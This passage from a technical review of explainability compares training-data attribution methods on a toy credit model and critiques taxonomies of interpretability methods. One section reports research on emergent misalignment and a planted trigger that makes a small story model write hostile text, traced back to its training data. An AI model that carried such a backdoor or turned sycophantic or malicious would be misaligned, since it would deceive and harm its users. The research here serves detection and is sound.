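For a nonzero estimate, suppose that training minimises half the sum of the squared errors plus half the sum of the squared weights. The fitted weights are then 1.4 and 0.8, and the prediction for (1, 2) is 3. For B the model returns 2.2 instead of 3, so the gradient is (−0.8, −0.8). Multiplying by H⁻¹ and 1/n gives an estimated change in the weights of (−0.16, −0.32), which would lower the prediction by 0.16 + 2 · 0.32 = 0.8. Actual retraining without B gives weights of 1 and 0 and lowers the prediction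 by 2. The estimate has the right sign but is less than half the right size, because the formula assumes a slight change to the training data and removing one of two examples is a large change. Removing one of 50,000 examples would usually be slight enough.

The Hessian, H, requires the most computation. For a model with p parameters and n training examples, calculating and inverting it takes on the order of np² + p³ operations, which is infeasible for a network with millions of parameters. Koh and Liang instead approximated the product H⁻¹∇L(z′) directly, once for each new example z′, and then multiplied it by the gradient of every training example. For larger models, researchers often use EK-FAC, which handles each layer separately. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026) use it in *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* to trace influence through internal features. They explain that EK-FAC summarises a layer's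 curvature in two smaller matrices, one for the activations that enter the layer and one for the gradients at its output. It rotates each gradient into the directions these matrices define, rescales it and rotates it back. It has to calculate the matrices only once.

### TracIn

TracIn estimates how much training on an example z changed the loss on a new example z′. Each time training uses z, it moves the parameters by −η∇L(z), which lowers the loss on z′ by about η∇L(z′)·∇L(z). TracIn adds up these amounts over the run, in practice using only a few saved copies of the model. It needs no Hessian and no retraining, but it does need the saved copies and a gradient for every training example at each of them.

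The same method can track the small model's output instead of its loss. If the weights start at 0, the steps on A raise the prediction by 1 in total and the steps on B raise it by 3. These totals equal the scores from the representer decomposition, because both methods measure what each example contributed while the other example was present.

Zhang and colleagues point out that influence functions and leave-one-out retraining give identical scores to two copies of the same example, whereas TracIn can score them differently. This is useful for studying the history of a particular run, but it also makes the scores depend on the order of the data. *f-INE* (2025) reports that an example had high influence when it was the first of its class and came early in training, and much lower influence when it came later. Scores from influence functions and TRAK also changed when the researchers shuffled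 the data.

### Datamodels and TRAK

A datamodel predicts a network's output on a given input from which examples the network was trained on. To build one, researchers train many networks on random subsets of the data, record each network's output on that input, and fit a linear model whose coefficients serve as the training examples' influence scores. Zhang and colleagues note that this is the same procedure as LIME, with training examples in place of words or image patches.

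The small model has four possible training sets. Its predictions for (1, 2) are 0 with no examples, 2 with A alone, 4.5 with B alone and 4 with both. The best linear fit gives A a score of 0.75 and B a score of 3.25. Adding A to an empty training set raises the prediction by 2, while adding it to B lowers the prediction by 0.5. A's score is positive because the datamodel averages these two effects.

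TRAK, which Sung Min Park and others introduced in 2023, estimates a datamodel by training on fewer subsets of the data. It approximates the network with a model that is linear in the parameters, which makes the learning problem convex, and represents each example by a compressed version of its gradient. Researchers usually average the results over several trained networks.

| Method | What the score measures | A | B | Main cost for the bank |
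|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | effect of removing the example completely | −0.5 | 2 | 50,000 more trained networks |
| Influence function | effect of a slight change in its weight | 0 | 0 | 50,000 gradients and an approximate inverse Hessian |
| TracIn, for the output | what its training steps did to the output | 1 | 3 | 50,000 gradients at each saved copy |
| Datamodel | its average effect over different training sets | 0.75 | 3.25 | many networks trained on subsets |

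All of these numbers are correct, so anyone who claims that "A mattered" needs to specify which of the four they mean. The differences between the questions are most extreme in a model this small, but they remain in large networks.

### Influence functions and convexity

The usual derivation of influence functions assumes that the training loss is strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point) and that training has reached that point. Neural networks generally satisfy neither condition. Koh and Liang tried the method anyway on a small image network that had not finished training, and the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86. They made the test easier by checking only the 100 training images with the largest estimated influence and by starting each retraining from that network instead of from scratch.

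*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) later found that influence estimates were fairly accurate for small, shallow networks but often wrong for deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, investigated where the errors come from. They identified five sources:

1. Influence functions describe what happens if training continues from the finished model, while the usual test retrains from the original starting weights.
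2. To make the Hessian invertible, researchers add a damping term, which in effect penalises moving away from the present parameters.
3. Most networks stop training early, so retraining also shows the effect of training for longer.
4. The formula replaces a curve with a straight line.
5. Software only approximates the product with the inverse Hessian.

The first three accounted for most of the discrepancy across tasks from regression to language modelling. In the small model, the first accounts for all of it. If A is removed and training continues from the weights 2 and 1, B still fits exactly, so the weights don't change and A's influence is 0, which matches the formula.

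Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions accurately estimate how a model would change if it had to get worse at one example while staying close to its present parameters and predictions. For five networks trained on handwritten digits, the estimates had correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 with this change. Their correlations with the effect of retraining without the example were lower, ranging from −0.55 to 0.45 when retraining started from scratch and from −0.28 to 0.51 when it started from the finished network.

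This is a good reason to use influence functions to find mislabelled examples, where only a rough ranking matters. It does little to justify using them to tell an applicant whether the bank would have approved the loan if certain past cases had not been in the data. That depends on what the model would predict if it were retrained without those cases, which influence functions estimate poorly.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) offered a second defence in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, proving that convexity is not necessary. Differentiating through the training steps gives a result that approaches the influence function as training goes on, except for a component in directions where the loss is flat. The proof assumes that training settles at a local minimum and that several technical conditions hold. In an experiment on predicting concrete strength, the correlation between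 the two calculations reached about 90 per cent late in training.

### Randomness between training runs

Training the same network twice on the same data usually gives two different models, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. The difference can easily exceed the effect of one training example. In the small model, removing B lowers the prediction by 2 or raises it by 8, depending on the starting weights. B's influence is therefore +2 in one run and −8 in the other, and the average, −3, is far from both.

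Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that leave-one-out tests are "not broken, just noisy". On their view, data attribution should predict how the whole range of possible outputs shifts, and it takes many training runs to see the tiny shift that one example causes. They also show that the average prediction can miss an example's effect. In a simple regression task, removing one example shifted the average the most, while removing another barely moved it but made the predictions vary much more from run to run.

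Separating the effect of a single training example from training noise takes many training runs. *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 runs to measure the individual effects of just 50 training examples on GPT2-small. For each of 50 random seeds, it trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each left out one example. Runs with the same seed had the same starting weights and data order, so most of the noise cancelled out.

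*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) instead fixes all the randomness in training and estimates how one specific model would have turned out if its data had been different. An auditor of a deployed credit model probably wants this estimate because that specific model refused the loan, while a developer deciding whether to collect more data of a certain kind needs the average over training runs.

### Testing the estimates by retraining

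In 2023, Roger Grosse and others used EK-FAC to apply influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. According to *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), they found that the influence scores mostly reflected surface features of the text instead of its meaning, although the matches were more abstract in larger models. Checking such scores by retraining models of that size many times would take a prohibitive amount of compute. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that several studies have since found that influence estimates for language models can correspond only weakly to the effects of deleting or reweighting data.

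For smaller models, the standard test is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Researchers draw many random subsets of the training data, train a model on each and record its output for one input. They then predict each output by adding up the scores of the examples in the subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, so it is 1 if the predictions rank the retrained models perfectly and about 0 if they are no better than guessing.

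By this measure, Ilyas and Engstrom's MAGIC method was a large improvement over existing methods. It works backwards through every step of the training run to compute the exact slope of the output with respect to each example's weight. When the researchers removed a random 1 per cent of the training images from an image classifier, MAGIC scored 0.96 and the best existing methods scored about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97, while the existing methods did no better than chance.

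Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) reproduced the result with their own code in *Bergson*, a software library for data attribution. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times and averaged the LDS over 50 test passages.

| Method | How it estimates influence | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | differentiates through every training step | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | divides training into a few segments and treats each as uniform | 0.39 |
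| EK-FAC | uses the final model and layer-by-layer curvature | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | uses the final model and compressed gradients | 0.18 |

Researchers can now predict the effect of removing data almost perfectly, but only under favourable conditions. The share of examples removed must be small, because a slope describes only small changes, and MAGIC's accuracy falls as that share rises towards 20 per cent. Training must also be "smooth", meaning that a small change in the data weights doesn't change this slope wildly. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth, but Ilyas and Engstrom found that they could often fix this by treating the first few hundred steps as given, which leaves the influence of the data in those steps unmeasured.

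MAGIC also has to repeat its calculation for every output it explains, and each repetition takes 3 to 5 times as much computation as training the model. For a single output of the image classifier, this took 15 minutes on one processor, and TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. But the running time of TRAK and EK-FAC hardly grows with the number of outputs, so they become faster than MAGIC when there are many to explain. MAGIC and SOURCE also need the intermediate states of training. Quirke and colleagues note that only the final weights are available for models such as Llama and Qwen, so outsiders can use these methods only on fine-tuning that they carry out themselves.

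Retraining a large model hundreds of times is impractical, but retraining it once without some of its data is feasible. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens, most of them from a dataset related to hazardous knowledge, and used MAGIC to score each token's influence on the model's answers to biosecurity questions. Retraining without the top-scoring 10 per cent of tokens raised the loss on these questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when a random 10 per cent was removed. The scores therefore identified a group of influential tokens, but this test can't show whether the scores ranked individual tokens correctly.

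### Examples that can replace one another

If the small model's training set contained A twice, removing only one copy would not change the prediction, so leave-one-out retraining would give each copy a score of 0. Removing both would still raise the prediction to 4.5. Large text collections contain many near-copies, so this problem is much more common there than in the bank's table of loans.

*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives a more general case with four groups of training data. The output is 1 if the training set includes at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4; otherwise it is 0. Removing any one group from the full set has no effect, but removing groups 1 and 2 together changes the output to 0. Four separate scores cannot express this. The LDS only partly reveals the problem, because it tests how well sums of scores rank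 the results of retraining. A method that predicts the output for each subset directly can preserve effects that are lost in the sum.

Adding up scores is still useful in practice because it makes the most influential sets easy to find. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) explains that if effects add up, the most influential set of 100 examples is the 100 with the highest scores. Otherwise, finding that set would require searching through an astronomical number of sets. Data Shapley, which averages an example's effect over training sets of every size, divides the credit between duplicate examples, but computing it exactly takes even more retraining.

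### Facts, grammar and keyword search

For language models, many researchers instead test whether the highest-scoring documents contain what the model needed to learn. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value. These facts could not have appeared in the model's earlier training, so the researchers knew which documents had taught it each one. For a fact stated in N documents, they measured the share of those documents that a method ranked in its top N.

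With one document per fact, TRAK found about 90 per cent of the documents. With 50 per fact, it found less than 10 per cent, and EK-FAC's share fell from 70 to 45 per cent. When irrelevant documents worded like the test question were added, TRAK found almost none of the relevant ones. BM25, a decades-old keyword search formula that does not use the model at all, did well throughout, partly because the invented functions had unusual names.

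Part of the explanation is the same as for the zeros in the small model. The usual loss for a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives it, and its gradient contains the factor 1 − p. Once the model has learned a fact well, p is close to 1 for the tokens that state the fact, so they contribute almost nothing to the score. Yu and colleagues switched to a loss without this factor, −log[p/(1 − p)], and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. For one simple gradient method, the share of correct documents rose from 1 per cent to 100 per cent. The new loss also improved the methods' performance by up to 4.9 times on an existing benchmark that checks the results by retraining.

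The main test measures provenance more than influence. When 50 documents contain the same fact, removing one should make little difference, so each should get a low influence score. They should still rank above documents about other functions, but with the usual loss they often didn't.

Sindlinger and colleagues added retraining to this kind of test. They trained small language models from scratch in pairs, one on all the data and one without the sentences that showed a certain grammatical pattern or supported a certain fact. They kept only the test cases that the first model got right and the second got wrong, which is good evidence that the removed sentences mattered as a group. They then checked how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences came from that group.

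The results depended heavily on what the model had learned. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the top ten sentences came from the right group. For reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself", the share was at most 30 per cent, while BM25 reached 100 per cent. For facts, influence functions reached at most 35 per cent. They beat BM25 there, but the researchers ranked sentences by the difference between their scores for a right and a wrong answer, so a keyword search could match little more than the name of the answer. Each result also comes from a single training run, so some of the variation may be noise.

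Influence estimates can miss the training sentences that state a fact the model has learned, such as that Paris is the capital of France. For a model trained on Wikipedia, only 19 per cent of the top ten sentences ranked by K-FAC, a close relative of EK-FAC, named both parts of such a fact, and 66 per cent named just one. The estimates may be wrong, or the model may have learned partly from sentences that don't state the fact, such as ones that mention only Paris. Removing the supporting sentences lowered its accuracy on these facts only from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent, so it had evidently learned much of what it needed elsewhere. The experiment can't settle which explanation is right, because the researchers often removed sentences that named one part of a fact along with those that named both.

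## Two principles of sorting in one division, and how other classifications compare

A sound classification sorts things by one principle at a time, into classes that don't overlap and that together cover the field. Every item then has a unique place, which *Logical Division*, a review article by Martin Frické, counts among the advantages. Sorting a library into novels, French books and paperbacks breaks these rules. It mixes content, language and binding, so a French paperback novel belongs in all three classes and an English hardback atlas belongs in none.

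The division into local explanations, model internals and data influence has the same fault. "Local" describes a scope, while "internals" and "data influence" describe explaining factors. An attribution graph belongs in two classes because it explains one prediction by the model's internal features. A chart of how income generally affects the bank's scores belongs in none of the three, because it uses an input feature as the explaining factor and doesn't explain a single prediction.

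Zhang and colleagues' definitions avoid this fault because they differ only in the explaining factor. Renaming the first group from "local explanations" to "explanations by input" would make the labels match the definitions.

### Six cells instead of three classes

Giving each principle its own axis produces a grid of three explaining factors by two scopes. Existing methods fill all six cells.

| Explaining factor | Local: one prediction | Global: the whole model |
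|---|---|---|
| Input features | SHAP | partial dependence plots |
| Components | attribution graphs | Network Dissection |
| Training examples | influence functions | *Mechanistic Data Attribution* |

SHAP, attribution graphs and influence functions are all local methods because each explains a single output. SHAP divides that output among input features, an attribution graph traces it through the model's internal features, and influence functions link it to training examples.

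A partial dependence plot shows how the model's average output changes with one input feature. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) describes the method as setting that feature to each of its values in turn and averaging the output over the dataset. The curve for income therefore summarises the model's output for all the bank's applicants.

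Network Dissection, which David Bau and others introduced in 2017, assigns a concept to each filter in an image network. A filter is a component that responds to a particular visual pattern. The method compares where the filter is active with image regions that people have labelled, and picks the concept with the largest overlap. The resulting label applies to the filter whatever the image, but it doesn't show how much the filter affects the output.

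*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces components of a language model to the training examples that shaped them, and intervenes on the data to check the result. It counts as global because these components take part in many predictions. Of the six placements, this one fits least well, because the method explains a part of the model rather than its outputs. Data valuation fits the cell better because it concerns the model's overall performance.

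The small model f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ shows that the two axes are independent. Its prediction for (1, 2) is 4.

| Explaining factor | Global: holds for every input | Specific to (1, 2) | Local: contributions to the 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input features x₁ and x₂ | weights 2 and 1 | values 1 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| Hidden units h₁ and h₂ | output weights 1.5 and 0.5 | activations 3 and −1 | 4.5 and −0.5 |
| Training examples A and B | multipliers 1 and 1 | dot products 1 and 3 | 1 and 3 |

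In every row, the local number is the global number multiplied by the input-specific number. Each explaining factor therefore supports both a local and a global explanation.

### How scope changes an explanation

The simple multiplication works only because the model is linear. In the network that refuses anyone with either high debt or many late payments, explanations at the two scopes can differ greatly. Suppose that the four combinations of high or low debt and many or few late payments are equally common. A partial dependence plot would show that high debt raises the refusal rate from 50 to 100 per cent. But an applicant with both problems would still be refused if their debt were low.

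*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) shows that scope also affects how hard sufficient reasons are to compute. A set of input features is a sufficient reason if fixing them at their current values guarantees the same prediction, whatever values the other features take. For the applicant with both problems, high debt alone is a sufficient reason for refusal. A global sufficient reason must guarantee the prediction for every applicant, which here takes both features, because an applicant with low debt could still be accepted or refused.

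A looser version requires only that fixing the features gives the same prediction with some minimum probability. For example, the network refuses an applicant with low debt and many late payments. If neither feature is fixed, a random applicant gets the same outcome with probability 3/4. Fixing debt at "low" reduces this to 1/2, so adding that feature weakens the explanation. Averaged over all applicants, however, the probability rises from 0.625 with no features fixed to 0.75 with debt fixed and 1 with both fixed.

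Bassan and colleagues proved that this global average never falls when another feature joins the set. A program can therefore start with all the features and discard them one at a time while the probability stays above the minimum. When it can't discard any more, no smaller set of the remaining features is enough. This method fails for a single prediction, because removing two features together may work where removing either alone does not. For a decision tree, finding such a minimal set takes polynomial time for the global average but is NP-hard for a single prediction, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case. The same is true of neural networks if the probabilities come from a fixed dataset. Two explanations can therefore cite the same factor and take the same form, yet need very different amounts of computation because of their scope.

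### A defence of the mixed labels

Researchers still use the labels partly because each roughly corresponds to one of the communities that developed the methods, and most methods within a community long had the same scope. Schwalbe and Finzel's table of more than 50 methods shows this pattern. They mark none of the heatmap methods, which score the pixels or words of an input, as global. They mark all eight methods for analysing internal representations as global, though three of these marks are in brackets. In 2021, "local" was therefore a fair shorthand for explanations by input.

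The shorthand has since become less reliable, as attribution graphs show. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) classes both ROME and ACDC as mechanistic interpretability, but it labels ROME local and ACDC global. ROME locates and edits individual facts, while ACDC searches for circuits automatically. Even so, "global" is too broad a label for ACDC, because a circuit usually explains one kind of prompt and not the whole model. ACDC would fit better in a third category for methods that explain groups of predictions.

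Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, defends imperfect taxonomies more generally, arguing that the field is too broad for one useful scheme to cover, so every scheme leaves something out. This is a good reason to tolerate mixed labels as chapter titles, but it doesn't justify inferring one property from the other, for example that an explanation based on a model's internals must cover the whole model.

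### Sorting by stage, access, technique or result

Many surveys first divide methods by whether the model is explainable by design or explained post-hoc. This division is not sharp. Speith notes that a decision tree may grow too large to read and then need post-hoc methods itself. Schwalbe and Finzel add two intermediate classes: blended models, which are only partly interpretable, and self-explaining models, which return an explanation with each prediction.

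Another common classification divides methods by the access they need. Model-agnostic methods need only inputs and outputs, while model-specific methods need something from inside the model. Schwalbe and Finzel again find cases in between, such as DeepRED, which extracts rules from the outputs of a network's layers without using its full architecture. Practitioners can use this classification to see which methods are possible with the access they have. But it puts Integrated Gradients in the same class as circuit analysis, although only circuit analysis explains the model's internals.

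A taxonomy can group methods by how they get their information, such as by perturbing something or following gradients, or by what they return, such as scores, a simpler model or a set of examples. LIME resembles activation patching in technique, since both alter something and observe the output, but it resembles Integrated Gradients in result, since both return scores for input features.

Speith matches these principles to audiences. People developing methods need to know the techniques, while people choosing a method for an application usually know what kind of result their users want. Audiences also differ in the scope they need, since a rejected applicant wants to know about one decision and a regulator wants to know whether the model discriminates in general.

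### One method, several classes

Speith compared eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 that contained or proposed taxonomies, and found four approaches. One paper sorted methods mainly by technique and one mainly by result. Five used separate dimensions, such as stage, access and scope, and four combined elements of the other three approaches in a single tree. Speith did not select the papers systematically, so the counts are weak evidence about the whole field, but the papers' disagreements over particular methods are informative.

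These classifications describe LIME in three ways, as a surrogate model, as explanation by simplification and as feature importance. The first two mean the same thing, because "simplification" in these papers means building a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original. "Surrogate model" and "feature importance" are both correct descriptions, because LIME builds a linear model and reports that model's coefficients.

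Two of the papers gave opposite classifications of Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that passes differences from a baseline backwards through a network. McDermid and others called DeepLIFT perturbation-based and Integrated Gradients gradient-based. Samek and Müller classed Integrated Gradients under local perturbations and DeepLIFT under methods that use the model's structure. Both methods compare the input with an altered one and use the network's structure to do it, so each fits either class, and the reviewers need not have misunderstood them.

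The classifications differed even more for other methods. One paper listed counterfactual explanations as local explanations, and another listed them as example-based explanations. TCAV, which measures how much a user-chosen concept matters to a class, appeared once as a concept model and once as a meta-explanation, a category for methods that combine the results of other explanations.

The four papers with combined trees put explanation by simplification, feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation side by side on the lowest level. Speith points out that LIME could plausibly go in all four classes. These trees have the same fault as the three-way division, since they place "local" beside classes that have nothing to do with scope. Only one of the four papers acknowledged that a method could belong to several classes.

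Schwalbe and Finzel reviewed more than 70 surveys and merged their terms into one taxonomy. They describe methods by seven main criteria and separate locality from the object of explanation. Their objects include the model's processing, its inner representations and its development during training, which roughly correspond to input, internals and data. Each method therefore has several properties instead of a single category, so an explanation by internals can also be local.

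Using separate criteria doesn't guarantee that classifications agree. Schwalbe and Finzel mark influence functions as global, while Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, classify explanations by influential training examples as local. The same formula gives a local explanation when applied to one refused applicant and a more global one when its scores are summed over a whole test set. Scope is therefore more a property of a particular explanation than of the method that produced it. This would also explain why Palikhe and colleagues mark edge probing, which tests what a language model's activations reveal about sentence structure, as both local and global.

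### Surveys of language models in 2025 and 2026

The same inconsistency appears in recent work on language models, but "mechanistic" now causes more of it than "local". In *Explainability of Large Language Models*, Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) divide the field into local explainability and mechanistic interpretability. They use "mechanistic" as another name for "global", for explanations that account for the behaviour of the entire model. An attribution graph for one prompt would then fit both categories. Their own list of local methods includes the analysis of individual neurons and layers. Data influence has no obvious place in this division, though they report that an earlier survey by Singh and others classed it as global.

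*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) instead contrasts mechanistic interpretability with models that are interpretable by design and with post-hoc methods. This sets a category defined by explaining factor against categories defined by stage, although most mechanistic work is itself post-hoc. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) has four headings: post-hoc explainability, mechanistic interpretability, human-centric explainability, and applications and challenges. The last isn't a kind of method. Shilpika and colleagues begin with three levels (local, global and mechanistic) but then list scope and the object of explanation as separate dimensions, which is sounder.

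Authors also disagree about what "mechanistic" includes. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, puts attribution to input features, components and training examples under mechanistic interpretability. It even includes Integrated Gradients, which it describes as working without access to internal structures. Barez and colleagues exclude input attribution and data attribution from mechanistic analysis. Counts of papers on mechanistic interpretability could therefore differ widely depending on which definition is used.

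Kancharla avoids the word and groups methods for language models as attention-based, gradient-based, feature attribution and example-based. These groups overlap too, since gradient methods such as Integrated Gradients are a kind of feature attribution. Kancharla acknowledges this and observes that the field has no universal taxonomy.

Other recent schemes apply their sorting principles separately. Palikhe and colleagues sort methods by the architecture of the language model they apply to, and record scope in a separate column. This is consistent but scatters similar methods, since feature attribution appears under every architecture. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of where language models' data comes from, treats scope, stage and access as three distinctions that can be combined. Madsen and colleagues sort attribution methods by input, concepts and training data, and only then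 divide the concept methods by stage, so each level of their scheme uses one principle, as a sound division requires.

### Three proposed remedies

Speith proposes a combined taxonomy, a searchable database and a decision tree. The taxonomy has separate dimensions for stage, scope, access, technique, result and output format. A method may have several values in one dimension, so LIME can be both a surrogate model and a source of feature scores. Librarians have long used this approach. ISKO's encyclopedia article *facet analysis* quotes the classification researcher B. C. Vickery, who described facets as groups of terms that each derive from a single characteristic.

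This removes the contradictions over LIME, but Speith's version has no dimension for the explaining factor, which is whether an explanation cites the input, the internals or the data. Counterfactual explanations and TCAV both fall under feature relevance, although counterfactual explanations concern input features and TCAV concerns concepts that the user defines. Speith suggests separating them with subcategories, but a full dimension would be better for anyone who wants to know the explaining factor. However, a taxonomy can have too many dimensions. One of the eleven papers lists more than 30, and Speith concedes that a list that long no longer gives an overview.

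A database would let users filter methods by any of these properties and see which combinations have no method yet. It would be useful only to the extent that its entries were consistent, and the existing reviews were inconsistent. If two editors disagree about whether influence functions are local, the database will contain the view of whoever made the entry. Recording each use of a method separately would solve that problem, but it would add work in a field that produces several hundred papers a year.

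The decision tree is the most practical of the three, and Arya and colleagues had already built one at IBM for a software toolkit. Users choose a method by answering whether they want to explain data or a model, whether they want to explain one prediction or the whole model, and whether the model already exists. In an example Arya and colleagues give about a bank, the tree leads a loan officer who wants to check a recommendation to a method that finds similar applicants. It leads a refused applicant to a method that identifies what to change in the application, and an executive who wants to know whether the model is reasonable overall to a simpler model that imitates it.

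The tree works well for these users because it starts from their questions and settles scope before the kind of explanation. But some of its endpoints combine different kinds of explanation. Similar and influential training examples share an endpoint, although these are often different examples. On the global side, partial dependence plots share an endpoint with visualisations of a network's layers, so an executive who asks how income affects scores gets the same recommendation as an engineer who asks what a layer detects. A question about the explaining factor on both sides of the tree would separate these cases, and the endpoints would then correspond to the six cells of the grid.

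## Methods that fit two classes or none

The grid of explaining factors and scopes rests on two assumptions: every explanation uses only one kind of factor, and every explanation is of a model output. Several methods violate one or both.

### Training examples behind an attention head

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* traces an attention head in a language model to the training examples that shaped it. Its main case is the induction head, which continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. The method changes the standard influence formula in two places:

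I(z) = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f,

where f takes the place of the loss on a new example, and all the derivatives run over the head's own parameters instead of the whole model's. The function f measures how well the head does its job. For an induction head, the researchers repeat a block of random tokens and record how much the head raises the score of the token that came next the time before. A positive I(z) means that giving training example z more weight would strengthen the head.

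The researchers tested the scores by retraining the four smallest models in Pythia, a family of open language models. These have 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters. For each model, they scored every training example used while the induction head formed, between 0.8 and 1.2 million examples. They then repeated that part of training, either ignoring the gradients of the highest-scoring examples or inserting extra copies of them. These changes involved at most about 10 per cent of the scored examples, except in the largest of the four models, where the copies came to about 12 per cent. Ignoring the examples slowed or weakened the formation of the head, and copying them sped it up. The same changes to random examples made almost no difference.

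Many of the top examples were highly repetitive, such as XML files, LaTeX, database rows and a single nonsense string repeated many times. To test whether the method had only found repetition, the researchers also inserted examples that the scores had not selected but that contained the same repeated word pairs and triples. These examples helped less than the selected ones.

The scores are much better at explaining when a head forms than why it forms at all. Whichever examples the researchers dropped or copied, the heads ended up about equally strong, and an induction head continued to develop even when they excluded 95 per cent of the examples in the window from training. It is therefore fair to say that particular examples made a head appear sooner, but false to say that they built it. The formula also omits indirect effects, such as when an example strengthens an earlier head that the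 induction head depends on. In the 160-million-parameter model, some heads weakened under the intervention while others grew stronger, so a single head may be too small a unit for attribution.

The test based on function, implementation and training history clearly places the method under data attribution, although it also resembles mechanistic interpretability. Its scores concern the training history because a different training set could have produced the same parameters but different scores. Unusually, the scores explain a component of the model rather than an output, as Captum's neuron attribution also does. The three-way division doesn't capture this difference because it classifies explanations only by what they cite.

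### Training examples behind an internal direction

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, change the target in another way. Someone who wants to know which data made a model flattering or malicious must normally pick one flattering or malicious answer and trace that. Influence functions then tend to return training examples that share its wording. Concept Influence replaces the answer's loss with the strength of an internal direction v, such as one that a probe or a sparse autoencoder has found. Up to a sign and a constant, the score of a training example z is

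∇(v · a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where a(x) stands for the activations at one layer for a test input x. The score estimates how far z moved those activations along v.

The main benchmarks concern emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. Kowal and colleagues used four datasets, each half harmless, containing extreme opinions, insecure code, dangerous medical advice and faulty solutions to school mathematics problems. They fine-tuned two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, ranked the examples, removed the highest-ranked ones, retrained, and had a language model rate the retrained models for "evil" and sycophancy. Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all the datasets and both traits, but it did not always beat simpler methods. For sycophancy in the Qwen model, projection difference did best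 on the opinions and medical advice datasets.

The researchers also ran a small test with a known answer. They trained a 33-million-parameter story-writing model to produce hostile text whenever a trigger appeared, and looked for internal directions that had arisen only in that training. They then traced those directions back to the data without specifying the trigger. This separated the trigger examples from the harmless ones with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.946, where 1 is perfect.

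Concept Influence is no faster than the method it modifies. The speed-ups in the study come from cheaper approximations to it:

| Method | What it computes for each training example | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | effect on the loss for a test answer | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | effect on the direction v | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection difference | how much further the example's answer points along v than the model's own answer | 142 seconds |
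| Vector filter | how far the example's activations point along v | 57 seconds |

The times for influence functions and Concept Influence leave out the inverse Hessian, so the real gap is wider.

The vector filter is about 20 times as fast and did very well on real data. Fine-tuning a model on a public collection of assistant conversations raised its score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67, but raised its "evil" rating from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training only on the 5 per cent of examples that the filter ranked safest gave the same benchmark score with an "evil" rating of 0.8. But on the faulty mathematics, the filter sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all.

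The vector filter is probably not data attribution. It runs the model as it was before fine-tuning, so its score does not depend on what fine-tuning did, and it can score a text that nobody ever trains on. It is a probe applied to candidate training examples, and its score forecasts their effect. This helps with choosing data in advance, but anyone explaining why a finished model misbehaves still needs to check the forecast by retraining, as Kowal and colleagues did.

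### Scores that belong to several factors at once

Some methods cite more than one factor. MOSAIC, Yao and colleagues' method for models that handle images and text, scores each combination of a training example, an internal feature and a position in that example. It first estimates the training example's influence on the prediction. It then multiplies each feature's activation at each position by the slope of that influence with respect to the activation. An auditor of a chest X-ray model could learn which training scan influenced a prediction, which internal feature carried that influence, and in which region of the scan. The region is in the training scan, not in the new patient's X-ray.

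In one test on questions about pictures, removing the 256 most influential internal features changed 38.3 per cent of the model's answers, compared with 8.3 per cent for the 256 most active features. In the most extreme case, removing the image almost reversed the ranking of training examples, with a correlation of about −0.80 between the rankings with and without it. The rankings of internal features stayed positively correlated, at up to about 0.80. Two explanations of the same prediction can therefore differ greatly in stability, depending on whether they are based on training examples or internal features.

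The small model f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ also has scores of this kind, such as the 2 that example B contributes through x₂. The three-way division covers the totals of such scores but not the individual scores.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Sebastian Bach and others introduced in 2015, scores pixels or words, so every survey files it under explanations by input. It starts with the output and passes it backwards through the network, one layer at a time. Each unit hands its relevance down to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

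Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ) · Rₖ.

Here aⱼ is the activation of unit j, wⱼₖ is the weight from j to unit k in the next layer, and Rₖ is the relevance that k has received. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output.

This rule often gives noisy pictures, so researchers use variants. A common one passes relevance only along positive contributions. The table shows the results of both rules for the input (1, 2) on two networks that compute the same function as the small model.

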